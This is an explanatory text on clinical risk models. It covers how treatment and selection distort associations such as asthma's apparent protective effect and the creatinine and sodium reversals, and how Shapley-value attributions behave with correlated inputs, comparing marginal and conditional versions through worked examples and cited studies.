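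Each group's observed risk is an average over the care its patients received. For asthmatics this is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 20 = 8.3%, and for the others it is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4%. A model that includes asthma but not intensive care as a feature will predict these two risks. If a tenth of the patients have asthma, the average risk is 10.2%, and an accurate attribution gives asthma 8.3 − 10.2 = −1.9 percentage points.

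The attribution combines the effect of asthma with the effect of the hospital's response to it, which together make up the difference of −2.1 points between the groups. If only 20% of asthmatics got intensive care, as in the other group, their risk would be 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 20 = 17.4%. This is 7 points higher than the other group's risk, and those 7 points are the harm from asthma. Intensive care lowers the risk by 13 points for each of the extra 70% of asthmatics who get it, which takes 9.1 points off the group's risk.

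The sign of asthma's attribution therefore depends on hospital policy. In this example, asthma looks protective when more than about 74% of asthmatics get intensive care. If a hospital gave only half of them intensive care, their observed risk would be 13.5% and the attribution would turn positive, even though asthma itself had not changed. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* explains more generally that changes in treatment strategy can alter the associations between predictors and outcomes.

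A prediction of 8.3% is correct for an asthmatic who will get the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know the risk without it, which is 20%. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* says that scores used to decide whether to start preventive drugs such as statins need to predict this untreated risk. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of COVID-19 models, explains that a model which ignores later treatment predicts the risk under whatever treatment the patients in its development data received. That prediction is no longer correct if doctors change the treatment because of it.

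A model that makes this mistake can pass ordinary accuracy tests, and can even score better than one that doesn't. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* shows with simulations that a model that correctly predicts untreated risk will seem to overestimate risk in data where many patients got effective treatment. In the invented hospital, a model that predicted a 20% risk of death for asthmatics would look badly wrong, because only 8.3% of them die. Some methods can estimate untreated risk from such data, but they depend on causal assumptions.

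### Jumps and reversals at treatment thresholds

Treatment can reverse the apparent effect of a yes-or-no feature like asthma, and it can also change the shape of the risk curve for a blood test. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) tries to use these distortions to find treatment effects. It starts with the same pneumonia data as the 2015 study, collected from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. After adjustment for the other features, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. This confirms that the pattern does not depend on one fitting method, but it is not an independent finding, because both studies used the same patients.

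Their main subject is the thresholds that doctors use to decide whom to treat, which are often round numbers. For example, healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so a high level usually means the kidneys are failing. In an invented example, the risk of death without treatment is 10% at a creatinine of 2 mg/dL and rises by 5 points with each further unit, while treatment holds the risk at 15% at every level. Doctors should then start treating at 3, where the two risks are equal. If they all wait until 4, the observed risk rises to 20% just below 4 and drops to 15% just above it. If they follow the threshold loosely, and treat nobody at 3, half the patients at 4 and everyone at 5, the observed risks are 15%, 17.5% and 15%, which form a peak at 4 instead of a sudden drop.

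Lengerich and colleagues ran eight such simulations, one for each combination of four assumptions about how a treatment helps and two ways of using a threshold, strict or loose. All the odd shapes in the results were either jumps or reversals, in which the risk falls where it should rise. They wrote two automatic tests for these shapes. The first checks whether a curve with a jump fits the patients' outcomes better than one that replaces the jump with a straight slope. The second looks for places where the curve changes from rising to falling. It ignores valleys because these usually mark a healthy range with danger on both sides.

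They applied the approach to three versions of MIMIC, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The versions span about three decades and contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. Some artefacts faded over time. The sharp rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function, became much smaller, and so did the jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60, but a jump at 80 remained in all three versions.

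Two reversals persisted or grew:

- **Sodium.** A healthy level is 135 to 145 mEq/L, and the risk of death rose on both sides of that range. But in all three versions it began to fall again at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145.
- **Creatinine.** In the newest version, the risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. This reversal had become stronger since the previous version.

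The newest version also records treatments. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above about 150. Their use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow, round-the-clock form of dialysis, rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that treatment had lowered the sickest patients' risk, and that offering it to patients with lower creatinine might save more lives.

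### Can the shape of a curve reveal a treatment effect?

The simulations show that treatment thresholds can produce jumps and reversals in risk. But inferring from a reversal that dialysis caused it is justified only if nothing else is likely to produce the same shape. The recorded treatments partly support the dialysis explanation. The rise in dialysis at a creatinine of 6 mg/dL fits the falling risk at high creatinine, but the rise at 3 mg/dL occurs where the risk is highest.

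One way to test the idea is to look only at patients who had dialysis. If the reversal arose because some patients were treated and others were not, it should shrink or disappear in this group. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients*, studied 1,600 such patients from intensive care units across the United States. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those with creatinine below 4 had died, compared with 21.9% of those at 4 or above. After adjustment for other illnesses, vital signs, treatments and blood tests, low creatinine was still associated with 1.77 times the odds of death. The result was similar in MIMIC. In *Continuous renal replacement therapy outcomes in acute kidney injury*, where every patient received continuous dialysis, creatinine above 3 was also associated with lower odds of death (0.56 times).

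Chang and colleagues offer explanations unrelated to who gets dialysis. Muscle produces creatinine, so a low level can mean that a patient has lost muscle through age, poor nutrition or long illness. Excess fluid also dilutes creatinine, and 30.1% of the low-creatinine group had fluid overload, against 13.7% of the others. *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality of patients*, a Korean study of patients on continuous dialysis, found that those with more muscle on their scans were less likely to die. High creatinine can therefore be a proxy for both failing kidneys and greater muscle mass, two unrecorded factors with opposite effects on risk.

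Selection also complicates the dialysis studies. Doctors start dialysis for several reasons, and a patient who gets it despite fairly low creatinine probably had another serious problem, such as fluid in the lungs. Dialysis is then a collider, like glucose in the breakfast example, and looking only at dialysis patients makes those with high creatinine seem less likely to have the other dangers. In Chang's low-creatinine group, 54.4% needed drugs to support their blood pressure, compared with 31.4% of the high-creatinine group. These studies show that a reversal of this kind can appear without a difference in who was treated, but they do not refute the treatment explanation for intensive care patients as a whole.

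Randomised trials are a better test of whether earlier dialysis would help, because chance decides who gets it. *Timing of renal replacement therapy initiation for acute kidney injury* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined 11 trials with 5,086 critically ill patients. Within 28 days, 38.4% of the early-dialysis group and 38.0% of the delayed group had died, a risk ratio of 1.01 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.09). Low blood pressure was more common in the early group (15.7% against 11.0%), as were infections related to the treatment. Only 62.5% of the delayed group ever had dialysis, since many patients' kidneys recovered without it. The trials defined an early start in various ways, and few used a creatinine threshold, so they do not exactly test treating everyone with creatinine between 3 and 5. They still make it unlikely that wider use of dialysis would bring the benefit that the curve seems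 to show.

The sodium reversal does not appear in every study. In *Prognostic consequences of borderline dysnatremia*, 30-day mortality rose steadily with sodium at admission to intensive care, from 16.6% at normal levels through 22.5%, 32.1% and 39.9% to 54.5% at severely high levels. These are raw rates, while the MIMIC curves adjust for other features. *Altered consciousness mediates the effect of hypernatremia, but not hyponatremia, on mortality*, a study of 195,568 American patients, did adjust and found a plateau. Compared with patients in the lower part of the normal range, the odds of death were 1.89 times as high for sodium between 145 and 150, and 1.86 times as high from 150 upwards. According to the study, part of the harm from high sodium comes through reduced consciousness. If a model also includes a consciousness score, its sodium curve will leave out that part and look flatter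 than the total effect.

Studies also disagree about how fast to correct high sodium. In *Relationship between Rate of Hypernatremia Correction and Outcomes in Hospitalized Patients*, which covers nearly 38,000 people, slow correction was associated with fewer deaths in hospital. *Rate of Correction and All-Cause Mortality in Patients With Severe Hypernatremia* found better survival with rapid correction. The first study also found that patients corrected slowly were more often discharged to a nursing facility or hospice, where deaths would not count as deaths in hospital. Both studies had records of how fast sodium fell, but these did not settle whether faster correction is better.

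Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some jumps may come from sparse data and that firm causal conclusions would need prospective studies. Their tests help find places where a model's curve contradicts medical knowledge, but someone still has to find out whether treatment, selection, a proxy or chance caused the contradiction.

### Does recording the missing variable solve the problem?

If asthma looks protective because information about care is missing, adding that information should make the effect disappear. Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, in *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (2012), came close to testing this in 1,520 patients from 75 British hospitals during the 2009 flu pandemic. Of the asthmatics, 11.2% died or needed high-dependency or intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others (odds ratio 0.51). Milder illness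 at arrival is unlikely to explain the difference, because more of the asthmatics were short of breath and needed oxygen. Intensive care cannot explain it either, because the study counted it as a bad outcome.

Myles and colleagues then added possible explanations to the model one at a time. Age, other illnesses, and antivirals or antibiotics in hospital made almost no difference to the odds ratio. Adjusting for inhaled steroids before admission changed it to 0.63, and adjusting for arrival within four days of the first symptoms changed it to 0.64. Adjusting for both gave 0.73 (95% interval 0.45 to 1.17).

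The paper's conclusion that steroids and early admission explained the association is stronger than its results support. By the paper's own criterion, a full explanation would bring the odds ratio close to 1, but 0.73 is only about halfway from the original 0.51 to 1. The interval includes both 0.51 and 1. In a model with more variables, the odds ratio was 0.62.

Intensive care alone does not seem to explain the lower mortality of patients with asthma in other data. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,469 MIMIC patients with severe sepsis, all of them in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. After adjustment, the death rate at any given time was 35% lower with stable asthma (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.97).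 The 17 patients who were having an asthma attack seemed to do worse than patients without asthma, but they were too few to support a firm conclusion. Huang and colleagues suggest that the immune response in asthma may help the body fight infection. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* also reports lower mortality with asthma among COVID-19 patients in Spain, with an odds ratio of 0.78.

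Age may explain some of the raw differences between asthmatics and others. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues studied 4,079 pneumonia patients and found that those with asthma were nine years younger on average. But the 2015 pneumonia model included age, so a simple age difference is unlikely to explain its asthma term.

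Selection is another possible reason, and because of it, adding a treatment to a model can make an explanation worse. In the next invented hospital, a fifth of pneumonia patients with asthma are severely ill, as are a fifth of those without. Nobody records severity. Doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care, but send other patients only if they are severely ill.

| Risk of death | Severe, with intensive care | Severe, without | Mild, with intensive care | Mild, without |
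|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 25% | 50% | 3% | 5% |
| No asthma | 20% | 40% | 2% | 3% |

Asthma raises the risk and intensive care lowers it in every comparison in this table. The observed risk is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4% for asthmatics and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4% for the others. A model with asthma as its only feature therefore correctly links asthma to higher risk.

If the developers now add intensive care as a second feature, the model will predict more accurately, but asthma will appear protective and intensive care dangerous. Among patients in intensive care, the risk is 7.4% with asthma, because most of the asthmatics there are only mildly ill, and 20% without asthma, because everyone else there is severely ill. Among patients without asthma, the risk is 20% in intensive care and 3% elsewhere. Both effects have the wrong sign, and recording the severity of the illness would correct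 them.

Huang's study adjusted for a severity score, so this mechanism could affect its result only through differences the score misses. Huang and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor would need a hazard ratio of about 2 to fully explain the result. Unmeasured severity could have an effect that large in critically ill patients.

### Why a recorded treatment can look harmful

Doctors tend to treat the patients they are most worried about, so a record of treatment also reflects how ill the patient seemed, including signs the doctor saw but didn't record. Researchers call this confounding by indication, or by severity. In the notation above, severity is the missing U, and its harmful effect is γ. Treated patients are more severely ill, so δ is positive. If γδ is larger than the treatment's own benefit, the model gives the treatment a weight with the wrong sign.

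Steroids in the British flu data look like an example. Asthmatics who got steroid tablets or injections in hospital had 0.36 times the odds of a severe outcome, while other patients who got them had 3.53 times the odds. The drug may act differently in the two groups. But steroids are a standard treatment for an asthma attack, and 46% of the asthmatics got them, so receiving them is weak evidence of how sick an asthmatic was. Only 11% of the other patients got them, and doctors may have reserved them for those who were getting worse. A model with a single term for steroids would average over the two groups.

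The review *Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* describes how much adjustment can change such an estimate. Across 15 studies of severe influenza, patients on steroids had 2.30 times the odds of death. In the five studies that adjusted for other differences between patients, the figure was 1.31, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.80, which includes no effect. No randomised trials were available to show whether better adjustment would have lowered it further.

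Adjusting for more variables does not necessarily bring an estimate closer to the truth. *Association between pre-existing respiratory disease and its treatment, and severe COVID-19* followed a large population and compared regular users of inhaled steroids with everyone else. The users' hazard ratio for death from COVID-19 was 2.63 at first and 2.04 after adjustment for lung disease. It fell to 0.94, which suggests slight protection, when demographic factors were added, and rose to 1.15 when illnesses related to smoking were added. The third and fourth models therefore lead to different conclusions, and a reader cannot tell from the estimates alone where to stop adding variables.

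An attribution can at least help find features whose values may reflect both disease and care. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) distinguishes Shapley values for a model of the outcome from those for a model of who gets treated. In the first invented hospital, an attribution for a model of intensive care admission would rank asthma highest. Readers could then see that the asthma value in the death model might reflect treatment, but they could not learn the effect of asthma or of treatment from this ranking.

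An explanation can misrepresent a treatment's effect even when the reason for the treatment was recorded. People with type 1 diabetes usually take insulin with meals, and more for larger meals. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two neural networks on one patient's glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake. Their typical errors in predicting glucose 30 minutes ahead were almost the same, 21.4 and 21.7 mg/dL. But SHAP showed that in the slightly more accurate network, insulin mostly raised the predicted glucose, because the network had learned the combined effect of the injection and the meal. The other network first passed insulin and carbohydrate through a layer based on known physiology, and it learned that insulin lowers glucose.

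The researchers then used each network to recommend extra insulin in simulated replays of five periods after meals. The network with the wrong sign never recommended any, so the patient's glucose stayed in the target range 60.9% of the time, as in the original data. With the other network's 30-minute predictions, that share rose to 80.7%. This was a small test on one patient, but the difference between the networks had not been apparent from their accuracy scores.

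## How is credit divided between inputs that move together?

Many hospital measurements are as closely linked as insulin doses and meals. Systolic and mean blood pressure move together, and laboratories calculate the kidneys' estimated filtration rate (eGFR) from creatinine. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* gives both pairs as cases where SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily.

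That warning reflects two problems. Chance can decide which of several almost equally accurate models the fitting procedure finds, and the attribution method then needs a rule for filling in left-out inputs. These problems are independent, so agreeing on a rule would not make the choice of model less arbitrary.

### How chance picks the model

The penalty in L1 regression (Lasso) can make the choice of model depend on chance. Suppose two standardised inputs (average 0, standard deviation 1) have a correlation of 0.9 and the same true relationship to the outcome. The fit minimises half the average squared error plus 0.5 × (|b₁| + |b₂|), where b₁ and b₂ are the inputs' weights.

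In a sample of about a hundred patients, chance might give the first input a covariance of 2.00 with the outcome and the second a covariance of 1.84. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. The first input gets a weight of 2.00 − 0.5 = 1.5, which already accounts for 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 of the second input's covariance. The remaining 0.49 is less than the penalty of 0.5, so the second input gets no weight. If the two covariances were swapped in another sample, the second input would get a weight of 1.5 and the first would get none.

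Elastic net avoids this by adding a penalty on the squared weights. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* explains that elastic net spreads weight among correlated inputs, where Lasso picks a few. The squares of weights 2 and 0 add up to 4, while those of 1 and 1 add up to only 2, so sharing the weight gives a smaller penalty.

Researchers can measure how stable a model's selection of inputs is by refitting the model on bootstrap samples, which are random samples of patients drawn from the original data with replacement. *Development and validation of a machine learning-based predictive model for early outcomes* did this 1,000 times for a Lasso model of surgery for arm swelling after breast cancer. The severity grade and the volume of swelling before surgery had a correlation of 0.67. Lasso kept the grade in 83.4% of the refits and the volume in 61.3%, and the paper cites this as a reason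 to prefer the grade. Preferring the more frequently selected input is a sensible way to shorten a model, but it doesn't show that volume matters less to the patient, since the two measurements overlap.

*Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* interprets the same kind of result more cautiously. Its Lasso model kept C-reactive protein in only 34.0% of refits, but kept the percentage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in 96.0%. Both tend to rise with inflammation, so the model may have used the neutrophil percentage in place of C-reactive protein. The paper warns that these frequencies do not rank the predictors by importance when the predictors are correlated and the penalty is fixed.

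Boosted trees can also favour one of two similar inputs. Each tree splits the patients on whichever input reduces the error most. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, a random detail of training, such as which patients the first tree receives, can determine which one that tree uses. Later trees correct only the remaining error, and the chosen input has already explained most of what the other could have.

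*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) calculates how unevenly credit is divided between two correlated inputs. Under simplifying assumptions about how the trees divide up the signal, the input that the first tree picks gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. The ratio is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. In practice the imbalance is smaller, because one tree captures only part of the signal. Lasso gives the other input no credit, so the ratio is infinite. For a random forest, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because the trees do not build on one another.

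They also proved, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of correlated features can have three properties at once: matching the model it explains, staying the same when developers retrain the model, and placing every feature above or below every other. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that matches each model must change between them, and a ranking that stays the same must fail to match one of them. A ranking can have the first two properties only if it leaves the pair unranked. For two fully interchangeable features, retraining reverses the order half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

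One remedy is to train at least 25 models with different random seeds, average their SHAP values, and report a tie between inputs when the difference is within the noise. This avoids ranking inputs that the data can't separate. But the average describes all 25 models together, so a hospital could use it to explain a patient's score only if that score also came from all 25.

Other studies suggest that the top of a ranking is often more stable than the rest. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* trained models on different stretches of glucose data and compared their SHAP rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.49 for XGBoost, 0.65 for a random forest and 0.68 for CatBoost. XGBoost and CatBoost both use boosted trees, so the type of model alone does not determine stability. The rankings may also have changed because the stretches of data really differed. The most recent glucose readings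 and the insulin still active in the body stayed near the top throughout. *Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance of young German canoe sprint athletes* refitted an XGBoost model 200 times. The leading feature ranked first or second in nearly all the refits, but most of the other eleven ranged from second or third place to eleventh or twelfth.

### Two ways to fill in a left-out feature

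Even for a single model, Shapley values depend on how the left-out features vary in the average prediction v(S). There are two common definitions:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The x with subscript S stands for this patient's values on the kept features, and the X with the barred subscript for the left-out features. The marginal version draws the left-out values from the whole population. The conditional version draws them only from patients who resemble this one on the kept features. Some papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". If the features are independent, the two versions give the same answer.

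*Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) explains marginal and conditional values in terms of patients. For a marginal value, we take a random patient, replace some of their inputs with our patient's, and find the average change in the prediction when we also replace the input being credited. For a conditional value, we take a group of patients who share some of our patient's characteristics, and find the average change in the group's prediction when we require its members to share the characteristic being credited as well.

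The two standardised inputs from before, which have a correlation of 0.9, illustrate the difference. Our patient has a value of 1.5 on both. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ all predict 3 for this patient, and each has an average prediction of 0. Across the population, the predictions of 2x₁ and 2x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.97 with those of x₁ + x₂.

For marginal values, the earlier rule for linear models (weight times distance from the average) holds even when the inputs are dependent. In the model 2x₁, the first input therefore gets a value of 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the second gets 0.

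Conditional values need one more fact. If the inputs follow a bell curve, patients with 1.5 on one of them average 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 on the other. For the model 2x₁, the average prediction is 0 with neither input known and 3 with x₁ known. With only x₂ known it is 2 × 1.35 = 2.7, because x₂ tells us a lot about x₁. With both known it is 3. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(3-0)+\tfrac12(3-2.7)=1.65,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(2.7-0)+\tfrac12(3-3)=1.35.$$

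For x₁ + x₂, knowing either input alone gives an average prediction of 1.5 + 1.35 = 2.85, so each input gets a credit of ½(2.85) + ½(0.15) = 1.5.

| Model | Marginal credit for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional credit for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 3 and 0 | 1.65 and 1.35 |
| 2x₂ | 0 and 3 | 1.35 and 1.65 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

The marginal values change completely from one model to another, though the three models would give most patients similar predictions. The conditional values barely change, but they give x₂ 1.35 points of credit in the model 2x₁, which does not use it. They also shrink the gap between the inputs from 3 to 0.3, but the ranking still reverses between 2x₁ and 2x₂. Caraker and colleagues likewise found that their result still holds for conditional values when two features have equal causal effects.

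### Patients who could not exist

Marginal methods fill in left-out inputs with values drawn from the whole population, which can produce physically impossible combinations. For a patient with a blood pressure of 85/50, such a method estimates the contribution of the systolic pressure by keeping the 85 and replacing the diastolic pressure with someone else's, perhaps 90. The model then predicts the risk for a patient at 85/90, whose pressure is higher between heartbeats than during them. If mean pressure is also an input, keeping 85 and 50 and drawing a mean of 95 is also impossible, because the mean must lie between the other two.

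*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a feature that developers calculate as the product of two others. Replacing one of these values with another patient's almost always breaks the equation. Even without an exact equation, many combinations of values are very unlikely. In the example above, half the population has x₂ below 0, but only about one in a thousand patients with x₁ = 1.5 does.

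Explaining a linear model with predictions for unrealistic combinations of inputs does little harm, because the model applies the same weights everywhere. A neural network or a set of trees may predict almost anything for patients unlike those in its training data, and the explanation includes these predictions. Suppose that on one ward, low systolic pressure and low mean pressure always occur together, in 20% of patients. The risk is 25% for these patients and 5% for everyone else, an average of 9%. One model uses only systolic pressure. A second model makes the same predictions for every real patient, but would predict 60% for a low systolic pressure with a normal mean, and 0% for a normal systolic pressure with a low mean.

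For a patient with both pressures low, the simple model's marginal credit is +16 for systolic pressure and 0 for mean pressure. In the second model, keeping only the low systolic pressure gives an average prediction of 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 60 = 53%, and keeping only the low mean gives 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 0 = 5%. The credit is therefore

$$\phi_{\text{sys}}=\tfrac12(53-9)+\tfrac12(25-5)=32,\qquad \phi_{\text{mean}}=\tfrac12(5-9)+\tfrac12(25-53)=-16.$$

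To a clinician, a low mean pressure would appear to protect the patient, but only because of predictions about people who do not exist. The conditional credit is +8 for each pressure in both models.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this kind of problem spoils an explanation. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In a normal case, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a good explanation should have given those five features the most credit. Marginal values didn't do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditional values failed far less often. The simulation favours conditional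 values to some extent, because its outliers differ from normal cases only in breaking a correlation. But doctors also look for abnormal combinations of otherwise ordinary readings.

### How inaccurate is the usual software?

Calculating exact conditional values requires knowing how each subset of the features relates to the rest. The 31 inputs of the Epic Deterioration Index have more than two billion subsets. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, is meant to estimate conditional values but treats the features as independent to simplify the calculation, so in effect it calculates marginal values.

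In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) tested this shortcut on simulated data for which they could calculate the conditional values accurately. With three bell-shaped features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every alternative tested was more accurate once their correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, the average error per value was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 1.181 for TreeSHAP, a faster method for tree-based models that was supposed to account for some of the dependence. The best alternative had an error of 0.199. It used similar cases from the training data when it had to match on three features or fewer, and assumed a bell-shaped distribution otherwise.

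The choice can also reverse a sign in real data. Aas and colleagues explained a model of mortgage default that used 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the largest increase in predicted risk was attributed to a certain group of features under their method, but Kernel SHAP attributed the largest decrease to the same group. Nobody knows the exact conditional values for this customer, so the simulations are the only reason to prefer one answer.

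All these errors are measured from the conditional values. They show that common software computes conditional values badly, but someone who wants marginal values would not count them as errors.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing and colleagues take that position. They argue that SHAP's theory wrongly uses conditional values and its software correctly calculates marginal ones, so bringing the software closer to the theory makes it worse. Their example is an algorithm that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where both are yes-or-no inputs that always agree. The conditional method gives half the credit to x₂, although changing x₂ never changes the output. They argue that explaining an algorithm means asking what happens when someone sets one of its inputs. Typing a new number into one field leaves the other fields alone, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. For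 the algorithm's inputs, the marginal average is therefore the same as the result of the do-operator.

Frye and colleagues object that a model's formula can mislead about how the model treats people. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then adjusted it to hide its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, because other inputs carry much of the same information as sex, but its marginal credit for sex fell to zero. The two networks had similar conditional values. An auditor using marginal values would therefore have approved the adjusted network, even though it treated people almost exactly as before.

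They also show that when a model predicts the true probabilities, v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S, so conditional values measure how much information each feature gives about the outcome. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched its conditional credit in the full model.

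*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that both sides are right about different tasks, and supports this with two experiments. In the first, which used a model of loan defaults, the researchers reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change that such a reset produces.

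The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Ranking a Lasso model's features by conditional values found more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal values. Lasso had sometimes picked a correlated gene instead of the true one, and conditional values passed some credit back to the true gene. But they also pass credit to correlated genes that have no effect, so the ranking is better for choosing which genes to test next than for identifying causes. An elastic net with marginal values worked about as well and took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

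Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between conditional and marginal values as a "catch-22". Conditional values require a second model of how the features relate to one another, which has its own errors, while marginal values require predictions for impossible cases.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues reply that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the clinical question. They also think that "true to the model" and "true to the data" are both overstatements. Marginal values are not purely true to the model, because they also depend on the other patients in the data. Suppose a model adds a cholesterol score and a blood sugar score, and the population averages are 0.5 and 1.5. A patient who scores zero on both gets a credit of −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar. At a hospital with different averages, the same model would give the same patient different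 credits. Conditional values are not true to the data if the model has learned the data badly.

For several clinical uses, they work out what each version can show:

- **Does the model use a patient's sex directly?** Marginal values suit this question. If a model offers surgery to all men and no women, and men are more often eligible, conditional values give some of the credit to eligibility and make the model look fairer than it is. A marginal value of zero is still not proof of fairness, because in an all-male dataset sex would get no credit even if it mattered.
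- **Does the model give different results for different groups?** Marginal values can mislead here, as the census example shows.
- **Which measurements could a shorter risk score leave out?** Conditional values seem suitable because they measure information, but a value of zero can hide effects in opposite directions that cancel out.
- **Why should this patient have this treatment?** They recommend neither version and prefer methods that use causal knowledge, provided that doctors know enough to supply it.

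This seems the most useful answer to the dispute, because a developer checking a model and a doctor choosing a treatment need different things. It also implies that a bedside display should state which version it uses, since the reader can't tell from the bars.

### Why neither version gives a causal effect

Marginal values, also called "interventional" values, describe the effect of changing the algorithm's inputs, not the effect of treating a patient. Janzing and colleagues distinguish these inputs from the patient's true features. On ward B, marginal and conditional values are identical because there is only one input, and both assign credit to the harmless low blood pressure.

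Both versions can be wrong even when the model has learned the true effect. Frye and colleagues describe a case in which disease severity, treatment intensity and mortality rise together, although treatment slightly lowers mortality at any given severity. In the following invented example of such a case, half the patients are severely ill, and severity alone determines who gets treatment.

| | Severe | Mild |
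|---|---|---|
| Share who get treatment | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of death with treatment | 40% | 5% |
| Risk of death without treatment | 50% | 10% |

A model that reproduces these risks is correct about the treatment, which lowers a severely ill patient's risk by 10 points. The average risk is 25.25%. For a severely ill patient who got the treatment, the two versions give it this credit:

$$\text{conditional: }\tfrac12(36.5-25.25)+\tfrac12(40-41)=+5.1,$$

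$$\text{marginal: }\tfrac12(22.5-25.25)+\tfrac12(40-45)=-3.9.$$

The 36.5 is the average risk among treated patients, 90% of whom are severely ill. Knowing that a patient was treated therefore raises the expected risk, and the conditional value attributes that increase to the treatment. The 22.5 is the average risk when severity varies as in the whole population, so the marginal value of −3.9 has the right sign. It still differs from the treatment's effect of −10 because it averages over treated and untreated patients and mixes the effects in mild and severe illness.

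In a real patient, changing one variable may also change others. A drug that raises mean blood pressure also raises systolic pressure, but a marginal calculation holds the other inputs fixed. A conditional calculation may do better or worse than a marginal one, depending on why the inputs are related. It does worse when the relation comes from a shared cause or a collider. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore proposes a version that also requires the causal structure.

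### Reporting, dropping or grouping related inputs

The simplest remedy is to print the correlations next to the SHAP values. *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients* (Ferreira and Elvas, 2026) does this for a model that predicts an abnormal heart rate 75 minutes ahead at a Lisbon hospital. Breathing rate had a correlation of 0.31 with pulse rate and −0.38 with oxygen saturation. Pulse rate and heart rate, which count the same beats, had a correlation of 0.94, with a variance inflation factor of 9.8. This factor is the variance of an input's weight divided by what that variance would be if the input were unrelated to the others.

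Ferreira and Elvas warn that such links may redistribute importance among the vital signs, and that SHAP values do not show what causes an abnormal heart rate. Their figures are provisional, since the paper lists its collinearity analysis as unfinished and has a placeholder where the number of false alerts should be. Readers can use a table like this to see which bars they should not compare too closely, but not to work out how the credit should have been divided.

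Another option is to drop one input from each closely related pair. *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, a study of repeat injuries after knee ligament surgery, did this in one of its logistic regressions. When two inputs from the same clinical domain had a correlation above 0.70, it kept the one that was easier to interpret clinically. Dropping an input makes the remaining weight more stable, but the dropped input becomes a missing feature. In the model x₁ + x₂, removing x₂ raises the weight of x₁ from 1 to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The study separately refitted its SHAP models 500 times and recorded how often each feature ranked in the top three and top five.

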